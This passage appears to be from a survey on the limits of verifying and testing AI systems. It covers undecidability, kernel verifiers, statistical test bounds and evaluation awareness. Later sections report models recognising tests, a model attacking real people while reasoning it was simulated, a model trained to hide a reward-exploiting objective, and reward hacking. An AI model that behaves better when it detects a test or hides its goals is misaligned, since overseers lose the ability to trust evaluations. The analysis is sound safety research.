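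One of their illustrations has since become a counterexample. To show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs, they mention five-state Turing machines, about 40 of which nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. Starting from a blank tape, the longest-running five-state machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

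### Building systems from proven parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building aligned models from parts proven to have the desired property. This works only if combining the parts preserves that property. Halting is clearly preserved, because each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a stack of layers always finishes.

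They argue that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This is true only if the length of the input is also limited. Pérez-Acle's counterexample is a program that takes a number n and answers 1 if a given program M stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. It always halts, but deciding whether it ever answers 1 is the same as deciding whether M halts. Language models do have a limit on input length, so in principle someone could check every prompt. In practice there are too many to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens.

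Alignment doesn't seem to carry over from parts to the whole the way halting does. A matrix multiplication is neither aligned nor misaligned, and the same stack of them can produce a translation or a recipe for a poison, depending on the weights learned in training. Melo and colleagues actually construct a filter, in which a "judge" function inspects each output and replaces any that it rejects with a stock answer that it accepts. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, but the guarantee comes entirely from the judge and would hold for any model. They admit that defining the judge would be the main difficulty in practice, and they report no experiments.

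The paper also acknowledges that the guarantee is weaker for agents, because an agent calls its model repeatedly and the judge checks one output at a time. It proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop. The counter ensures that the agent halts, but a series of individually harmless steps could still add up to something the judge would have rejected.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that even a machine that halts loses its certificate when it rewrites itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem, under mild conditions, to the property of staying safe through the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

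The undecidability result is sound, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. A system that rewrites itself every night, alternating between "answer 1 to everything" and "answer 2 to everything", never stops changing, but we can easily prove that it will never do anything else. A more useful system could be built to adopt a new version only if a fixed checker accepted a proof that the version was safe. It would have to reject some safe improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts restrictions like this as a sacrifice of generality. No one knows how large that sacrifice would be. Each new version of a self-modifying system still needs checking before it runs, as any new program does.

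### What finite evidence can confirm

If no gatekeeper can classify every program, which rules can it enforce at all? Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that acts only on certificates, meaning finite pieces of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For three typical rules, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
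|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

A record of a program opening the safe proves that it broke the first rule, whatever it does next. If the safe is still closed, we can't conclude that the program follows the rule, because it may open the safe at the next step. To test the second rule, we can run the program with two different secrets and compare what it publishes. If one run has published less than the other, the program may be leaking the secret, or that run may just be slower. We can't prove that a program has broken the third rule, because a missing answer may still arrive, or that it will always follow the rule, because there is always another request.

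Pérez-Acle proves that, in general, certificates can cover every case of a kind of behaviour only if some finite record settles each case and nothing the program does later can reverse it. The practical advice is to write rules about things a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This advice is good where it applies, but it doesn't cover things an AI agent must never do, which make up much of what people fear from agents.

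Rules can still certify a great many programs where the table has a "no". But any sound set of rules (one that never certifies an unsafe program) fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. That program is "if these rules certify me, open the safe; otherwise do nothing". Sound rules can't certify it, because certifying it would make it unsafe. It therefore does nothing and is safe. We could add a rule that certifies it, but the longer set of rules would fail to certify another program built the same way.

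### What a time limit buys

If the operator stops every program after T steps, the gatekeeper needs to check only what a program does within those steps. It can do this by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, where the program's actions have no outside effect.

No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program than running the program up to the time limit. A program can contain a copy of the checker, run it on the program itself, and do the opposite of its verdict. The checker can avoid a mistake only by taking so long that the program reaches the limit before it can act on the verdict. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran each program for half the time, were wrong at every limit.

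To see how often ordinary programs cause problems, Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions each. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those broke the rule within a few steps. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs at any of these lengths. But the tests for secrets wrongly failed up to 0.37% of compliant programs, however long the tests ran. These programs published the same endless sequence at a different speed in each of two runs, so a test that stopped at any fixed time found one run ahead of the other.

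Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". This is convincing for random programs, although the error rates exclude programs that none of the methods could classify, which is where the hard cases would be. But code from an AI agent is nothing like a random program. Useful programs often run for hours and wait for outside events, so a violation could come late even if nobody planned it. And if whoever wrote the program, person or model, is trying to get it past the gatekeeper, the case to study is the adversarial one rather than the typical one.

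The gatekeeper can avoid this problem by not trying to classify every program. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it has to admit and none that it has to refuse. Safe programs that nobody needs can stay off the list.

### Checkers that refuse safe programs

Linux lets administrators load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bug can crash the whole machine. Before such a program runs, a verifier checks it and rejects it if it can't prove the program safe. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier first rejects programs that have unbounded loops or exceed a size limit, which is one million instructions for privileged users. It then simulates the program and tracks what each value could be, to catch operations such as reading memory out of bounds.

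The drawback of the eBPF verifier is that it also rejects safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identified 72 changes in well-known eBPF projects that developers had made only because the verifier had rejected safe code. In 27 of these, the program exceeded the verifier's complexity limits and the developers had to split or simplify it. One team needed two programs for a cache but had to write seven. Even very simple programs can fail. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes one that does little more than add one to a number, and the verifier rejects it if the compiler's optimizations are switched off.

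Rice's theorem guarantees that some safe programs will always fail verification, but it doesn't explain most of these failures, which better methods can fix. The Linux patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) uses a large external solver to search for a proof when the kernel's verifier can't show that a program is safe. The kernel only has to check the proof, which takes about 5,000 lines of code and at most a few seconds. With this change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) makes a smaller improvement. Its modified verifier accepted all five test programs whose only unsafe operation was in code that could never run, all of which the current verifier had rejected.

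Soundness can also fail in practice. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), mistakes in the verifier's code can let unsafe or malicious programs through, and frequent changes make such mistakes harder to avoid. Jia and colleagues report that eBPF's developers no longer try to support untrusted users, and that the verifier's job is to catch honest programming errors. A similar checker may therefore not be adequate for code from an untrusted AI agent. Rex, the alternative that Jia and colleagues propose, checks some properties while the program runs. For example, it uses a timer to stop programs that run too long, so nobody has to predict whether they would have finished.

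Engineers can also write software with a proof in mind from the start. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. Xavier Leroy's CompCert compiler has a proof that its translations preserve the meaning of the source program. When Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on random programs in 2011, they found errors in every one, but the errors in CompCert were all outside the parts covered by the proof. People designed both systems so that each piece would have a clear purpose they could reason about, but training does not produce neural networks with that kind of structure.

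### Proving things about neural networks

Computing time is a bigger obstacle to certifying the models in use today than Rice's theorem is. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) notes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a fixed context window and finite precision, because such a model cannot carry out arbitrary computations. This reasoning doesn't cover an agent that can run code and store files. The time limit comes from a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do it quickly in every case.

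The networks that Katz and colleagues studied are hard to verify because of their units, each of which passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are "on", meaning they pass on their input, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues still proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 such units, or about 10^90 combinations, because their solver could rule out most combinations without examining them one by one.

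Faster methods give up completeness. They calculate a range for each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs, layer by layer. The ranges are never too narrow but are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. The eBPF verifier rejects safe programs for much the same reason. Sun explains that the verifier tracks a range for each value without recording how the values are related.

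Agarwal combines these limits into much the same result as Gumbau Mezquita's first theorem, that no method can be sound, complete and fast at once. NP-completeness supports this if P ≠ NP. Agarwal also argues, less convincingly, that a fast checker can examine only finitely many inputs, so it can't distinguish two systems that differ only on the others. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Testing may fail to tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but a checker that can read the program can read the threshold. The argument therefore applies to judging a system by its outputs alone, not to verification that uses the network's parameters.

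The experiment has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method based on ranges could certify the property on only 49% of the region. This shows the limits of that method, but an exact check would have been easy. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so at most 529 small calculations would show whether the property holds throughout the region. The property may also be false in places, since the network classified only 95% of a test grid correctly.

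*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of a contest in which organizers run competing tools for verifying neural networks on standard hardware. By 2022 the contest already included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the largest language models have thousands of times as many. The properties to be verified were also modest. In some cases, a tool only had to show that altering one pixel of a given picture would not change its label.

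Researchers are trying to close the gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts two techniques for spreading the training of large models over many processors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) deals with transformers, the type of network used in language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), exact solvers and range-based methods currently work only for small networks, though verifying individual properties of models with billions of parameters may become feasible. Even then, proving that a model gives the same answer when a user rewords a question would fall far short of proving that it is aligned.

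### The missing specification

Every proof of safety needs a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The eBPF verifier has rules about memory, and seL4 has a detailed mathematical description of a kernel. No agreed statement of this kind exists for "aligned". Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has already written a perfectly reliable set of control rules, and Melo and colleagues assume a judge function. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the paper is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

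This difficulty would remain even if a machine could solve the halting problem. Such a machine could determine whether an agent's code will ever make a payment, but not whether the payment was theft, because that depends on who owned the money and what the owner had agreed to. A wrong specification can also be worse than none. Melo and colleagues mention game-playing systems that learn to collect points by exploiting the scoring instead of finishing the game. A correct proof that such a system maximizes its score would certify the wrong behaviour.

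Rice's theorem applies even without an agreed definition of alignment. Whatever behaviour people eventually call aligned, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves that way, provided that some programs do and others don't. Certifying a particular system, however, does require a definition. Until there is one, developers can certify narrower rules, such as that an agent's code cannot write outside one folder or spend more than a set amount. These rules cover only a small part of what people mean by alignment, but an operator can also enforce them by blocking a forbidden action when the program attempts it, without having to predict what the program will do.

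## How many clean test runs show that failures are rare

Developers can prove only narrow properties of an AI system before it runs, so they rely mostly on testing. Tests often find no serious failures, but the number of test runs limits how rare developers can conclude such failures are.

### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose each test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n tests pass is then (1−p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

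> (1−p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, a tester can therefore put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that this system fails less often than 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that would be 300,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests, which is the number of uses in three days. If one of n tests fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

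A small impossibility theorem applies here, because no analysis of n passes alone, however clever, can justify an upper limit on the failure rate much below 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, if testers claimed a failure rate below 1/n after n clean tests, a system that failed at exactly that rate would still pass all n tests about 37% of the time.

Many uses of AI don't need a limit lower than 3 failures in 10,000. That rate is fine when a failure is just a clumsy summary, and a robot surgeon only has to do better than human surgeons, who make mistakes fairly often. A lower limit matters when a single failure could be a disaster.

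### Software that must not fail

Engineers who write aircraft software faced this problem long before language models existed, and two papers from 1993 describe it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and the equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

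Such strict requirements make sense for airlines because their fleets fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Even when engineers fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward, showing that failures are rare can take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another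 long run without failure. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a model after a failure and counts the old version's passes in favour of the new one.

Three teams can also write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different versions tend to fail on the same ones.

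Testing may not reveal this dependence. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent, but a century of testing would probably show no joint failures. The same caution applies to AI monitors. Two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions will together miss 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if they miss the same ones.

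Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that a tester who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will be clean too. A tester who gives even odds of a million clean hours after such a short test must essentially have believed this before the test began. Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time, but the evidence came from years of use in many places.

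Aviation regulators deal with the problem by accepting evidence about how developers wrote and checked the software, instead of requiring a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the usual requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excludes software faults. The DO-178C standard requires stricter checks when a failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

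Most large airliners have turned out to be very safe, which is some evidence that this approach works. But a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be as safe as most earlier ones before that type has a safety record (Strigini, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification, and then two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people.

### What driverless cars have shown

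Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to driverless cars in 2016. Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. Less serious outcomes are more common and so need fewer miles:

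| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column allows for some failures and assumes that the cars are 20% safer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would complete the 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time, and cars with half the death rate only 22% of the time.

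In an exchange with Strigini, the software engineer Derek Jones objected that there is no reason to assume a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars were each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover billions of miles within 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use begins. Both points are right, because a large fleet can produce the evidence, but only by exposing the public to the risk first.

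This is largely what has happened since. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

There is now good evidence about crashes and injuries. The main independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, which the researchers had to judge from each crash report. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though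 the sample there was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their mileage.

Waymo's own figures cover all 271.3 million miles and use methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of 58. Given a count of three, the true average could be as high as about eight, at 95% confidence, which would still be a reduction of about 87%.

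Two features of the service complicate the comparison. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that its cars often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Empty seats probably don't explain most of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag went off were also down 82%, and these depend much less on how many people are on board.

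The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so its figures are compatible with anything from zero to about three fatal crashes. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would involve about three deaths. Zero deaths would therefore be barely enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, and one death would be too many to show it. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for a service that has mostly driven on city streets.

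The large drop in serious crashes makes it likely that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths too, but this is an inference from other outcomes. Confirming it by counting deaths may not take centuries, because Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles assumes an improvement of only 20%. If the true reduction in deaths is 80%, 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that the death rate is below the national rate. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach that total around the start of 2028.

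### Doing better than counting

Testers can justify a bound below 3/n by adding other information, but each kind of information requires a further assumption. For example, suppose evidence about how a system was built makes a tester 99% sure that it never fails in some dangerous way, and leaves a 1% chance that it fails once in 10,000 uses. After 10,000 clean tests, that 1% falls to about 0.4%, so most of the tester's confidence still comes from the evidence about how the system was built.

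The tester therefore has to justify the 99%. A developer's past successes help only if the new system resembles the old ones, and even then they are limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n earlier projects succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds should be put at (n+1)/(n+2), or about 92% for ten projects. For AI, the resemblance is also doubtful, because developers often change a model's size, training and tools between versions.

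Testers can also concentrate on cases where failure is more likely. Suppose that all dangerous failures come from 1% of uses, such as questions about chemistry. If a model passes 10,000 tests drawn from that 1%, its failure rate there is below 3 in 10,000, so its overall rate is below 3 in a million. At a billion uses a day, the upper limit on daily failures falls from 300,000 to 3,000. This depends on knowing where the failures are, because tests on chemistry questions won't find failures that come from questions about cooking.

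Engineers often test physical structures by overloading them, since a bridge that holds twice its normal load will presumably hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning rarely works for software, where failures come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Simulation has a similar weakness. Kalra and Paddock suggest it as a supplement to road tests, and it can produce far more miles than a real fleet. But a simulated mile is useful evidence only if the simulator reproduces the things that cause crashes.

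A third approach is to record how close each test came to failure. A tester can use a language model's probabilities to calculate how likely it is to give a forbidden answer, even if it never gives one in the test. Suppose the highest such probability is one in a billion among 100 prompts, one in 10 million among 1,000, and one in 100,000 among 10,000. This maximum rises a hundredfold each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. If this continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce the forbidden answer about one time in ten. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic worked on forecasting rare behaviours this way.

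The method uses information that a simple count of passes leaves out, and developers can use it to anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet. But it assumes that the trend continues beyond the prompts tested. A failure with a different cause, such as a secret phrase that switches the model's behaviour, might not produce near misses. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about software: a statistical model that is accurate for moderately reliable systems may not be accurate for extremely reliable ones, and experiments can't settle whether it is.

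### Assumptions that favour the tester

The assumptions behind 3/n are also idealized, and more realistic ones usually raise the upper limit on the failure rate. In voting theory, idealization exaggerated the problem instead, because treating every ranking as equally likely made cycles look far too common.

For example, 10,000 prompts might consist of 100 questions with 100 rewordings of each. If all the rewordings of a question pass or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. The tests may also omit a kind of request that makes up 1% of use. The model could then fail on every such request, which would be 10 million failures a day at a billion uses a day. If graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

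The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Users find new uses for a model, and some search for prompts that make it fail, so a rate measured on last month's requests may be too low for next month's. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave better in tests. If the tests are harder than real use, the true failure rate may instead be well below 3/n, but the tester needs evidence that they are harder in the ways that matter.

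The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini accepts that this is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. A developer who claims a failure rate below one in a million after 10,000 clean tests needs other evidence, because even under these generous assumptions the tests support only an upper limit 300 times higher.

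## Inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. A system that can detect when it is being tested could pass every test and still fail often in use.

Suppose one system is safe everywhere, and another gives the same outputs in every test but does harm in use. The test data are the same for both, so any analysis of the data gives the same verdict on both systems, and that verdict is wrong about one of them. Undecidability limits what a computer can work out, but this argument applies even to an analyst with unlimited computing power, because the data do not show which system was tested. More tests of the same kind won't help, since the harmful system would pass those too.

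### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this argument into a theorem about behavioural evaluation, which means judging an AI system only by what it outputs on chosen tests. It uses these definitions:

- *History:* a finite sequence of inputs from the tester and responses from the system.
- *Evaluation regime:* a testing procedure, which can reach only a finite set of histories.
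- *Alignment hypothesis:* a description of how the system behaves in every history, including those the tests never reach.
- *Evaluation awareness:* the system's behaviour depends on some signal that is statistically related to whether it is in a test, such as the format of the prompt.
- *Behavioural equivalence:* two hypotheses give every possible set of test results the same probability.
- *Verifiability:* no other hypothesis is behaviourally equivalent to this one.

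The theorem assumes that the tests reach only finitely many histories, that systems can act on the signal, and that two hypotheses agree on every tested history but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can distinguish the two hypotheses by behaviour alone.

To prove this, we calculate the probability of a tested history by multiplying together the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses, then averaging over the signals that can occur in tests. The inputs have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. The responses do too, because the hypotheses agree on every tested history. Every set of test results is therefore equally likely under both.

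The proof is sound, but its third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The result's relevance depends on whether real systems include pairs that behave the same in tests but differ elsewhere. In principle they clearly do, since a developer could train a model to answer a single untested question differently. Verifiability is also stricter than most testers need, because they only have to separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Two models that differ only in how they punctuate one untested answer would make each other unverifiable, even if both were perfectly safe. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and does not claim that testing is useless or that a model that passes is deceiving anyone.

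The proof holds without evaluation awareness, because two systems can differ on an untested input even if neither can recognise a test. But awareness affects how much harm an undetected difference can do. A system that can always tell tests from use can pass every test and still misbehave every time someone uses it. If it can't tell them apart, and the tests are a random sample of use, the 3/n limit applies and any undetected misbehaviour is probably rare.

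Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. The bridge always had blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent kept to the safe path everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A tester could have exposed the second agent by removing the guardrails from some of the tests. The theorem applies to one testing procedure at a time, so a better procedure can tell these two agents apart, but there will still be other pairs it cannot distinguish.

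Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. After about 1,500 examples, the model labeled every new prompt correctly. Santos-Grueiro concludes that ordinary training methods don't reliably exclude such systems. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behavior from examples that explicitly teach it, but doesn't show that a model would develop it without being taught. The behavior also mostly failed to carry over to reworded announcements, for which the model gave the intended label in only 16% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds.

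### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents performing tasks.

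*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and applied it to newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had put the same five questions to every model, but some models do much better with other wordings, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. The AUROC of the twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

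These scores may overstate how well a model recognises a test while taking one, because the models read whole transcripts and answered a direct question about them. The test transcripts included many short quiz questions, while the real ones included more coding sessions, so a model could score well partly by noticing the type of task. On the other hand, the method relies on models to answer honestly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether they do.

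None of the models recognised tests perfectly, but even imperfect recognition can greatly weaken a clean record. Suppose that a system misbehaves only when its situation looks enough like real use, and that it has passed 10,000 tests. By the 3/n limit, that record is still compatible with misbehaviour in 3 out of 10,000 tests, so we can assume its cutoff is there. If its ratings of tests and of real uses follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC determines how often it misbehaves in use:

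| AUROC | Misbehaviour in use compatible with 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.03% |
| 0.76 (lowest in EvalDetectBench) | 0.7% |
| 0.89 (highest in EvalDetectBench) | 4.5% |
| 0.95 (highest for agents in 2025) | 13% |
| 1.00 (perfect recognition) | 100% |

The top row is the 3/n limit, and the bottom row is the case that makes the theorem alarming. The rows between them are rough estimates because they depend on the tails of the curves, which these studies can't measure. They also assume the worst case, in which a system hides its misbehaviour as well as its ability to recognise tests allows. Nobody has shown that any of the models in these studies does this.

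Developers can make tests harder to recognise. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last response and having the new model write its own. The model then sees only text from real use. It may still recognise the test from the earlier responses, because Li and colleagues found that models rate a conversation as more or less test-like depending on which model wrote those responses. Replacing up to nine of the last messages didn't remove this effect. The method is also harder to use with agents, because a deleted action may have changed files or accounts that the tester would need to restore.

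### How often models act on it

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. Some evidence on this comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript of an automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

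As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that figure most, because recognising tests causes a problem for testers only if it changes how the model behaves. Even a model that recognises just a few tests is a problem if it behaves much better in them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found similar signs. In one such test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true, so this figure doesn't measure recognition either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common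 than the company believes.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about being in a simulation were therefore a poor guide to what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

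Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test. This is the theorem's problem in practice, because both explanations predict the same good results. Deciding between them would require changing how recognisable the tests are or looking at something other than the results.

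### Looking inside the model

The theorem also assumes that testers see only outputs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, shows how much further access can help. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including exploiting their errors, and to hide this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and did not find it.

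This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The successful teams could search the training data as well as study the model's internals, so the result doesn't show that they succeeded because they studied the internals. The exercise also isn't an example of the theorem, because the hidden objective affected the model's ordinary responses. The fourth team could in principle have found it from outputs, though the search was difficult.

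Testers with access to a model's internals can also deal more directly with its recognition of tests. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found patterns of internal activity related to being in a test, and changed how the models behaved on matters of safety by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. This confirms that awareness of a test can affect behaviour, and gives testers a way to estimate how a model would act if it didn't suspect one. The estimate depends on how well testers can find the patterns, since a model might represent the same suspicion in another way.

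Santos-Grueiro's framework allows for this kind of evidence. Two systems that give the same outputs are no longer equivalent if a tester can observe differences in their internal activity. A tester with the complete weights can always tell two different models apart because the numbers differ, but must then work out which differences matter. Methods for proving properties of neural networks can't yet do this for models of this size, so Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools for reading internals can provide guarantees.

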